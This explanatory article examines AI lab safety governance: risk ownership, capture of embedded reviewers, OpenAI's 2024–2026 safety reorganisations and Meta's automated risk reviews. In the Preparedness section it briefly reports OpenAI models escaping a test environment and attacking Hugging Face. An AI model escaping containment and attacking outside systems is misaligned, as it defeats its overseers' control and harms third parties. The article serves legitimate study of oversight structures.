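# Does moving AI risk ownership to builders weaken independent challenge of safety decisions?

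## What risk ownership and independent challenge mean

Risk ownership means that a named person or team must keep a given risk within agreed limits, and has to answer for it if the limits fail. Independent challenge means that somebody else tests the owner's judgement: somebody whose pay, post and standing do not depend on the people under review, and whose objections can change the decision. Banks have argued for more than twenty years about how to divide these duties. AI developers now face the same problem, because many of the risks of an AI model, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, depend on choices that its builders make. (Builders here are the people who train, develop and ship a model or product, and their managers.)

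The question became pressing at AI labs in 2026 because OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety in July, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

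### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new AI model and plans to release it in six weeks. The company's written limit for one risk is that the model, with its safeguards on, must not give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The head of the model team is the risk owner. She pays for the safeguards out of her budget, has her engineers test them, and signs a statement that the model is within the limit. If the statement turns out to be wrong, she will have to explain why.

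The challenger is a biologist in a separate testing team. After a week with the model, he finds that the filter blocks a dangerous question but lets it through when he splits it into five harmless-looking pieces. He reports that the limit does not hold. The head of the model team disagrees because she thinks the answers reveal little that a good textbook doesn't. The dispute goes to the decider, the person or body that makes the final choice. In this company that is the chief executive, who reads both accounts and delays the release by two weeks. The engineers rebuild the filter, the biologist's attack no longer works when he repeats it, and the chief executive approves the release. The head of the model team still owns the risk afterwards, so she watches for misuse and answers for every later update.

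The biologist never took over ownership of the risk. If he had built the new filter himself, he would have ended up testing his own work, and the company would have needed another challenger. The head of the model team didn't make the final choice either. In a smaller company she might, and the biologist would then have to take his objection to the person he was objecting to. He could still advise her, but he could change the outcome only by persuading her. Independent challenge depends as much on the chief executive's attitude as on the organisation chart. If the chief executive had promised customers a date and would have shipped regardless of what the biologist found, the testing team would not have provided independent challenge.

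### The three lines model

Banks usually describe these roles using the three lines model. The business owns its risks (first line), a separate risk function oversees how the business handles them (second line), and internal audit checks both (third line). The origin of the idea is uncertain. By 2003 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had noted that many firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a blog post from the risk software company Protecht. European associations of risk managers and auditors drew it as a diagram in 2010. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, adapted the diagram in 2013 and made it popular worldwide. The idea also has an important place in the 2011 operational risk principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank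 supervision, according to *The three lines of defence*, an editorial in the trade publication Risk.net.

Some companies adopted the three lines as a governance framework, but the IIA seems to have had a more modest aim in 2013. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk and governance writer Norman Marks recalls IIA leaders telling him that they wanted to explain how internal audit related to management and to other reviewers, not to give companies a framework to adopt.

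In its 2020 revision, the IIA made the first line responsible for providing products and services and managing the risks that come with them. Second-line staff provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Internal auditors give the board an independent opinion on whether all of this works; they answer to the board and have unrestricted access to people and records. In the release above, the head of the model team is first line and the biologist is second line. An auditor might check six months later whether the chief executive had seen the biologist's report before deciding and whether anyone had tested the updates, but would not redo the biologist's work.

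The auditor is more independent than the biologist. The IIA counts second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines (the chains of managers who set their tasks, pay and promotion), because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Auditors must stay out of those decisions and must not vouch for any activity they recently ran. The biologist can therefore be independent of the model team but not of the company, and the same limit applies to any safety team that advises on releases.

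The IIA revised the model in 2020 because its leaders thought the old version too defensive, and it dropped "defense" from the title. Its president, Richard Chambers, complained that the original dealt only with protecting value, whereas organisations exist "to create value and to serve customers", Corporate Compliance Insights reported. The IIA also wanted to give companies more freedom to choose their own structures. Jenitha John, who led the revision, said in the IIA's *Important update Three Lines Model* that organisations must determine "appropriate, pragmatic structures for themselves". The new text lets a company blend or separate first-line and second-line roles, and a footnote explains that the lines distinguish roles, not departments. A lab that folds its safety staff into its research division can cite this text in support.

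The IIA reissued the model on 8 July 2026, with boards as its main audience, according to its *Statements of Position*. The core is the same. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary by accounting firm contributor Doug Mims (2026), says second-line staff should keep "sufficient organizational separation" to notice patterns and emerging risks. Marks objects that the second line now covers anyone who offers expertise, support, monitoring or challenge, which could include the finance department and production supervisors. He treats that wording as new, but the IIA used almost the same words in 2020, so his objection holds for both versions. An outsider who learns that a safety team is "second line" knows that it helps with risk, but not whether it can delay a release.

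Practitioners are divided about the framework, and a commission of British MPs and peers criticised it after the financial crisis. According to the Risk.net editorial, the same senior risk managers at a London conference called it both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Among other things, they had difficulty deciding where to place specialist risk managers who sit with individual business lines, which is roughly the position of a safety researcher inside a model team. There is very little good research on whether companies with three lines suffer fewer failures than companies without them.

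### What makes challenge effective

American bank regulators came closer to defining what the biologist needs. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covers the quantitative models that banks use to value assets or estimate losses, and the harm that results when a model is wrong or misused. A guiding principle of the document is "effective challenge", defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

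Incentives are what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. The regulators wanted validation, which checks that a model performs as intended, to be done as a general rule by staff with no stake in the result. A biologist whose bonus depends on the launch date does not meet that condition. Competence means knowing enough to find the fault. A lawyer in the biologist's post might have accepted the engineers' word that they had tested the filter. Influence is the ability to get something changed, and the regulators judged a bank's validation partly by what the bank did about the problems its reviewers raised. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another, so an expert with nothing to gain from the launch still provides no effective challenge if everyone is free to ignore the report.

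On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the term "effective challenge" but changes its conditions slightly. Reviewers now need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to effect change. Independence replaces incentives as a condition, though the agencies still name misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest for banks to address.

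A larger difference is in what the regulators expect when developers check their own work. In 2011 they accepted that developers might do some of the validation, but called it essential that an independent party review that work critically and carry out further checks. The 2026 text has no such requirement. The agencies wrote instead that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". A separate department can do poor work, but a reviewer's independence depends a good deal on who sets the reviewer's pay and who can dismiss the reviewer, and those are matters of organisational structure. The agencies' sentence is best read as a warning that no structure guarantees good challenge, even though structure still affects it.

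AI developers are borrowing this definition from guidance that does not bind them and hardly binds banks. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on how banks use such systems.

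### Three changes that often pass for one

People say that a lab has "integrated" its safety work when it has done any of three things: made builders answerable for the risks of what they build, moved specialists into the builders' teams (known as embedding), or shrunk or closed the separate team that used to contest the builders' judgement.

A year before the release, the same developer's head of safety signed the statement on biological risk. Having the head of the model team sign instead makes the builders answerable, while the biologist can still keep his access to the model, his own manager and his route to the chief executive. Banks routinely work this way. Some of them must by law give their risk function a reporting line to the board, and even there, according to the IIA, managers in first-line roles "remain responsible for managing risk". Similarly, under SR 11-7, developers could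 do part of the checking, provided that someone independent reviewed it.

The transfer may even help the challenger. While the head of safety owned the risk, her staff designed the safeguards and then judged whether they were good enough. The IIA tells auditors to avoid this kind of self-review. Once the builders own the safeguards, the testers no longer judge their own work.

When the biologist is embedded, he joins the model team, goes to its meetings and learns about the filter while the engineers are still designing it, so he will probably find problems sooner. Whether he is still a challenger depends partly on whether the head of the model team now decides his pay and promotion or he still reports to the head of safety. It also depends on whether he can take an objection to someone above the head of the model team, and whether a second biologist outside the team tests the finished model.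 The word "embedded" doesn't specify any of this.

A company removes the challenger when it closes the testing team. Keeping the team but cutting its access to models, its time for tests, or its chance to raise objections before a release can have much the same effect. A company can do any of this without transferring ownership of the risk. The head of the model team may have owned the biological risk all along, and she would keep signing the statement with nobody to contest it.

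When a company makes several of these changes at once, staff numbers are a poor guide to whether independent challenge survives. A company can close its testing team, move every tester to a building team, and truthfully say that no safety specialist has left, even though the chief executive no longer hears from anyone outside the team that wants to ship. If a company closes a safety team that also owned the risks, and no builder takes them over, nobody is left to own those risks or to independently challenge decisions about them.

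Whether moving ownership to builders weakens challenge therefore depends on which of these changes the company made. If only the sign-off moved to builders, and the testers kept their incentives, competence and influence, challenge is as strong as before and perhaps stronger. If the company removed the testing team, challenge is weaker, whoever owns the risk. The first change can lead to the second, though. Once builders are accountable for a risk, a separate team that examines the same risk starts to look like duplication to anyone looking for savings, and it may be cut in the next budget.

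## How reviewers inside a building team lose their independence

Suppose the biologist from the earlier example joins the model team and keeps reviewing its filter. A year later, he calls a weakness minor when he would once have called it a reason to delay. Nobody has bribed him, and he believes what he writes. This is usually called capture, which means that a reviewer comes to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of the people under review. It can result from his pay, the data he works from, his attachment to the team, or his wish to be invited to the next meeting. Most of the evidence concerns auditors, bank supervisors and paid participants in laboratory experiments, so it applies to AI labs only by analogy.

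### Pay and promotion

A biologist who reviews a model's safety may press his objections less hard if the head of the model team writes his appraisal and decides his bonus. She doesn't have to threaten him, because he knows that a two-week delay will hurt her targets. Some risk staff at Wells Fargo were in a similar position before the bank's fake-accounts scandal, because they reported to the heads of the businesses they monitored.

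Pay can affect what reviewers think as well as what they are willing to say. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had commercial bank loan officers assess loans under different pay schemes. The officers, even those with many years of experience, rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than under pay for performance.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that advisers leaned toward their clients' side even in private valuations they were paid to get right. The study put 112 people in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. After advising the client, each adviser gave the experimenters a valuation that the client never saw, so there was nothing to gain from flattering the client. Advisers earned an extra $3 if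 this figure came within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company. The sellers' advisers still valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some got a flat $9, some earned more as their client got a better price, and some got a small base fee plus whatever the client chose to award them afterwards. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even the advisers on a flat fee favoured their clients. But the test was weak, because the 56 advisers were spread over six combinations of side and pay, and about nine in each is too few to detect a moderate effect. Together with the loan officers' ratings, the result suggests that a company should not let the builders decide the biologist's bonus, but shouldn't expect that to be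 enough to keep the biologist independent.

The biologist probably won't notice the change in himself. The advisers admitted to some bias when asked, but they badly underestimated it. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for their account of how professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If a board asks an embedded reviewer whether he is still objective, he will probably say yes and mean it, so his answer is very weak evidence that he is.

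### The builders' data and analysis

An embedded reviewer, such as a biologist checking a model's safety filter, usually starts from what the builders give him. The engineers choose which attacks to run against the filter, how to score the model's answers, and which failures to set aside as noise. If they report a 2% failure rate, he will tend to ask whether 2% is acceptable rather than whether they ran the right attacks. He could design his own tests, but that would take weeks, and the team's tests already exist.

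Auditors have the same difficulty. The client proposes a treatment and the auditor decides whether to accept it, rarely valuing the assets from scratch. Psychologists call the influence of a starting figure anchoring. Someone who considers a number, even briefly, more easily recalls facts that fit it, and mostly doesn't notice. In the valuation experiment, the advisers saw their clients' estimates before making their own, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.63 (the maximum is 1). Some of that correlation reflects which side people were on, since sellers and their advisers both tended to give high estimates.

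One simple remedy would be to make reviewers write down a view before seeing the builders' answer. Moore and colleagues tested something close to this on 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. Some auditors made their own valuation before considering the company's figures and others afterwards, but the order made no significant difference.

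The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it appeared among people with unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The finding about order is less useful for judging the biologist's position. All the auditors worked from the same facts, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the people under review also choose the facts.

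### Shared goals and friendships

A biologist who reviews a safety filter from inside the team building it can want the launch to go well even without a bonus. He has eaten lunch with the engineers for a year and has probably suggested improvements to the filter himself. If he writes a damning report, his friends will spend the weekend rebuilding it. He also picks up the team's sense of which risks are serious and which are only theoretical. This may matter more than the friendships, because sharing the team's view of risk doesn't feel like doing anyone a favour.

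Even a nominal attachment to one side can affect an expert's judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two scoring tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Deciding whether a model's answers give an amateur "substantial" help is similarly subjective, and leaves more room for bias than counting how many dangerous questions the filter blocked.

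Being on someone's side may bias a reviewer's judgment more than liking them does. In their third experiment, Moore and colleagues gave all the advisers flat pay and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met the client, some sat next to the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private valuations than buyers' advisers ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), but the chat made no significant difference. The experiment didn't test closer relationships, such as those between people who have shared an office for a year.

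In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed staff at two Dutch agencies that supervise banks and other financial firms. They measured how strongly the staff identified with the financial sector by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector identified with it slightly more. Those who identified with it more also rated their own work lower when asked to judge it as their boss would, except among supervisors who felt strongly that their job was part of who they were, where the study found no such link.

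Self-ratings collected at a single time can't show that attachment caused the poorer work. Veltrop and co-workers later added an experiment and reported that identifying with the sector leads to lenient supervision. If professional identity does have a protective effect, the biologist would benefit from regular contact with testers outside the model team, who can remind him what his job is. Some organisations also rotate reviewers before they become too attached.

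### Fear of being left out

An embedded reviewer is useful largely because builders tell him things early, but usually no rule requires them to invite him to design meetings or mention odd results. If he takes a small concern to the chief executive, they may become more careful about what they say in front of him. He therefore lets small concerns go, so that he will keep his access for when a large one comes up. Each of these decisions can be sensible, yet he may never use that access to raise a serious concern.

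The valuation experiment included a rough test of this, because some advisers depended on their clients for future business. Only 17% of these advisers endorsed the client's valuation without comment, compared with about half of the advisers on the other two pay schemes. But two-thirds of their suggested revisions urged the client to take a more extreme position, so that a seller would ask for more or a buyer would offer less, while 27% urged moderation. These advisers seem to have been trying to make themselves useful. There were fewer than twenty of them, and a few dollars were at stake, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, a board shouldn't take a long list of comments from an embedded reviewer as evidence of challenge without checking how many of them made the launch harder.

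### Examiners stationed inside banks

American regulators have stationed examiners inside the largest banks for decades, an arrangement close to embedding. Columbia finance professor David Beim told a Senate committee that William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked him in 2009, after the financial crisis, to lead a project on systemic risk (Beim, 2014). The resulting report, which drew on interviews with the New York Fed's own staff, described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and a habit of seeking consensus that weakened findings before they were issued. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

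The Federal Reserve paid the examiners, and no bank could promote or dismiss them. This closed off the most obvious route to capture, but the examiners still worked among bankers and relied on them for information. The evidence is limited because interviews can only show what staff believed had gone wrong, and there was no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks. Some of the silence also came from within the Federal Reserve, where people hesitated to contradict their managers, and moving the examiners out of the banks would not have changed that.

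### The case against distance

Keeping reviewers away from builders also has drawbacks. A distant reviewer may know too little to find the fault, and builders may ignore a report from someone they don't know. Research on bank supervision fairly strongly supports the first concern. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) examines banks whose local regulatory offices in the United States closed between 2002 and 2013, leaving more distant offices to supervise them. It compares these banks with others in the same county that answered to a different office, so both groups faced the same local economy.

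Once their supervisors were further away, the affected banks increased their lending by 6–10% and moved into riskier loans, and their overall risk-taking rose by 19–32% of the sample average. This suggests that capture was not the main problem, because more distant supervision should then have made the banks safer. Banks that had lost their local supervisory office before the 2008–09 crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail. The effect was larger where the new office was further away. Nearby supervisors seem to have been better at judging the quality of a bank's loans and making the bank set aside money for losses in time.

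Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found much the same. After one regulator closed field offices, the affected banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. The two papers cover some of the same closures, so the second is only partly independent evidence. Dessein, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Subordinates in Charge*, studied a reform that gave lower-level supervisors authority over some bank branches. Those branches became 57–80% more likely to face intervention. The researchers explain the increase by how much information is lost when junior staff have to pass it up to whoever decides.

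None of this supports putting the biologist under the head of the model team. Lim and colleagues deliberately chose small community banks, whose examiners travel from a local office rather than sit inside the bank. Those examiners were close enough to know the bank well, but they worked for the regulator. The closures are therefore good evidence for letting reviewers see the work early and often, but they don't show what happens when the people under review also control the reviewer's career.

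There is less evidence for the worry that builders ignore outsiders. *How internal and external supervisors influence employees' self-serving decisions* (de Waal, Rink and Stoker, 2015) reports a survey of 418 Dutch professionals. Those who felt answerable to their own top management were somewhat less likely to say that they put their personal interests before the organisation's, though the result was only marginally significant. Feeling answerable to someone outside the organisation made no detectable difference. In a second study, financial managers had to resolve an investment dilemma, and internal oversight again had the stronger effect. The researchers attributed this to internal overseers' power over people's positions. But the internal overseers in the survey were senior managers who could reward and punish. A safety specialist on the model team has no such power, and may have less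 influence than an outsider who reports to the chief executive.

### An illustrative calculation

An embedded reviewer's deference to the builders can outweigh his better knowledge of the system. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the builders of a model miss 20 faults. The embedded reviewer would catch 70% of them if he judged each one afresh, but half the time he accepts the builders' view that there is no problem, so he catches 7. A reviewer from outside the team knows the system less well and catches only 40%, but she judges every fault for herself, so she catches 8.

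With these numbers, the outsider does slightly better. If the embedded reviewer defers in a share *d* of cases, he catches 0.7 × (1 − *d*) of the missed faults, which exceeds the outsider's 0.4 only when *d* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

That assumes the builders fix every fault that a reviewer reports. Suppose they act on 90% of what their colleague raises but only half of what the outsider raises:

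| | Embedded reviewer | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the reviewer could catch, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Faults left after deference | 7 | 8 |
| Faults the builders fix | 6.3 | 4 |
| Faults that remain | 13.7 | 16 |

The embedded reviewer now does better than the outsider, even though the outsider still finds more faults. The embedded reviewer could defer in up to 68% of cases and still do better. The outsider would do better again if the builders acted on at least 79% of her findings, which a company might achieve by sending her reports to someone who can delay the release.

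This calculation multiplies knowledge, independence and influence, so the embedded reviewer gets 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the missed faults fixed, and the outsider gets 0.4 × 1 × 0.5, or 20%. As with the bank regulators' conditions for effective challenge, none of the three can replace another, and the company would usually gain most by improving whichever is lowest. That is independence for the embedded reviewer and knowledge for the outsider, whose influence is only slightly higher.

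The company could also use both reviewers. If their successes were unrelated, about 11 faults would remain. They would probably overlook some of the same difficult faults, though, so more than 11 would remain. Alternatively, the company could have someone other than the builders decide the embedded reviewer's pay and promotion. If that cut his deference from 50% to 20%, and the builders still acted on 90% of his findings, about 10 faults would remain. But that 90% might fall once he raised more faults, because he may previously have learned to raise only those the builders would accept.

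## Finding out what a reorganisation has moved

News coverage of a safety reorganisation tends to concentrate on whether a team has survived, but that is as poor a guide as staff numbers. It is more useful to trace the team's duties, by answering five questions for a date before the reorganisation and again for a date after it:

1. Who runs the tests?
2. Who combines the results across different risks?
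3. Whom do those people report to?
4. Who can delay a release?
5. What did the company publish about the change?

The earlier date should come before the company started discussing the change, because teams often shrink in the months before an announcement. Each answer should name a person or a post, since "the safety team" may cover dozens of people with different managers. It also helps to record each answer's source, because an official statement deserves a different kind of trust from a leaked memo. A board member or regulator can ask the company for any missing answers, but an outside reviewer may have to leave them blank.

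The question about combining results is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the biologist from the earlier example tests a model for help with biological weapons while a colleague tests it for help with cyberattacks. He gets past the filter by splitting up a question, and she gets a request for attack code past it in much the same way. Each calls the problem moderate. Their manager reads both reports and realises that the filter misses almost anything that arrives in pieces, a much bigger problem. If a reorganisation then moves the two testers to different teams, they may run the same tests and write the same reports, but nobody reads both. A board that asked only whether testing had continued would be told correctly that it had, and would not learn that nobody was comparing the results.

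The way to check reporting lines is to trace each tester's chain of managers up to the first person who also manages the builders. That person will probably settle most disputes between the two sides. In the example, that was the chief executive. If a reorganisation makes it the head of research instead, the chief executive may never hear about a dispute, even though the biologist has kept his job, his tests and his immediate manager.

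Job descriptions are often vague about who can delay a release, so it helps to find out what happens if a tester hasn't finished by launch day. The tester has some power over the release if it waits, but can only advise if it goes ahead unless a senior manager steps in. A company that publicly names the new holder of a duty gives outsiders something to check a year later.

### Three teams that OpenAI closed

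Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety. As far as their public descriptions show, none of them was responsible for testing new models before release. The company lost researchers and internal critics as a result, but who could challenge a launch probably changed less than the headlines suggested.

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than humans, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. The earlier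 date in a before-and-after comparison matters because someone who compared April 2024 with June 2024 would conclude that OpenAI had closed a generously funded team, when the team had apparently been short of resources for months.

The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. Brundage wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for his resignation.

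OpenAI created a smaller team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. By mid-August Achiam had left OpenAI too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

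A company can also lose safety staff without reorganising. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He attributed this to people "individually giving up", not to a coordinated decision. This is one former employee's estimate, but a comparison that relied on official announcements would have missed the decline.

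### The Preparedness team up to mid-2026

The Preparedness team's work was much closer to the biologist's. OpenAI set up the team in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025.

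After Candela's departure, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities, some on evaluations and some on safeguards. The company had also put all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had therefore spread the work across teams more than a year before the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded Preparedness.

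OpenAI then partly reversed course. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness, a post that had been without a permanent holder, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) listed duties including running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds, and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or deployment limits. As described, the role put one person in charge of both testing for catastrophic risks and comparing the results. OpenAI filled the post early in 2026 and still had a head of preparedness in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

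### Research and safety under one executive

Mia Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment, took charge of OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. His work had included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese, according to *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited a Wired report on an internal memo.

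Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. That fits with Chen having written the memo, though OpenAI's public statements about Jain don't mention it. Glaese's title covers both research and safety, but it isn't clear how much of the model-building she manages. The testers and the builders therefore both report up to Chen, and may already share a manager in Glaese. A tester's objection has to get past two executives responsible for research before it reaches the chief executive by the ordinary route.

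It is harder to say how much of this was new. Stan counts it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. If Heidecke also reported to a research executive, the reorganisation changed who managed safety but kept it under research. OpenAI's organisation chart for June 2026 would show who Heidecke reported to.

### The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists

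In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI called this part of "streamlining" ahead of a public share sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that no one seemed to have lost a job, but objected that no single team now had the whole picture.

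OpenAI replied on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several news sites. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors), all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget rewrote its story as *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and apologised for inaccurate information. It added that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team, without giving a source. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

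The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI doesn't dispute that different people lead the work on different subjects, and the Financial Times didn't claim that the work had stopped. "Existing teams" could have meant the teams that build the models, but OpenAI's reply clears this up. If the subject leads all report to Jain, they still work in the safety organisation, not under the builders they assess.

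The departure of the head of preparedness matters more than the argument about the team's name. In spring 2025, OpenAI divided the work by type of task, so the people who ran evaluations could in principle see results for every risk. In 2026 it divided the work by subject. A lead for biological risk can now follow that risk from the first test to the finished safeguard, which probably makes the work better. But the lead for cybersecurity has no particular reason to read the biologists' results, and there is no longer a head of preparedness whose job is to read both. Jain could do it, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and managing three people doesn't by itself produce one assessment that weighs their findings together.

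The table gives the answers for OpenAI to the first four questions.

| | Spring 2026 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff under the head of preparedness | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |
| Who combines the results | The head of preparedness, on paper | Unclear; perhaps Jain |
| Whom they report to | Heidecke, whose own manager is unclear | Jain, then Glaese, then Chen |
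| Who can delay a release | Unclear; the head of preparedness helped decide when to restrict one | Unclear |

OpenAI has committees that review releases, but an outsider can't tell from that whether Jain, or one of the subject leads, can hold up a launch. Chen said the reorganisation would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, but that role could be a veto or only a seat in the meeting.

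OpenAI also published little about the change. Most of the details came from a leaked memo and from the company's reply to a newspaper report, and Constantin noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of the work. In its reply, OpenAI didn't say who had taken over the head of preparedness's duties. It called Jain the head of safety, without the word "interim", which left it unclear whether her appointment was still temporary. Her status could matter because an interim head who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason not to annoy the executives who will choose.

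On 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These runs are training or testing sessions inside the company, so the promise doesn't cover the release of a finished model. It does suggest that the old rules left some doubt about who had the authority.

In early October, David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. These reports combine findings on many risks, so OpenAI lost another person with a view across subjects. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than any missing rule, and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety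 and security practices. Robinson's complaint points to a limit of the five questions, since a company could give good answers to all of them and still leave its testers far too little time to do their work.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta's 2025 changes went further in moving decisions to builders. Until then, human reviewers assessed nearly all new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They looked for risks to privacy, harm to children and the spread of toxic content, and a feature could not launch until they approved it. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would confirm that it had met these requirements. People would still review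 some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but in most cases the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review.

The product team therefore supplies the facts that the AI system uses to judge the project. If the team's engineers don't realise that a feature could help strangers contact children, they won't mention this in the questionnaire, and the system may have no way of finding out. A human reviewer who depended on the same engineers might at least have asked an awkward question. The power to delay a launch moved even more clearly to the builders. Launches used to wait for a human reviewer by default, but now they mostly wait only if the builders want them to.

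Former staff objected to both changes. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking and missed significant risks. Another former executive, who spoke anonymously, expected higher risks from launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition.

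Meta replied that it wanted to streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents NPR obtained showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The documents don't prove the reply false, because an individual project in one of these areas might be low-risk, but they make it important to know who decides that a project is low-risk and how often that decision is wrong.

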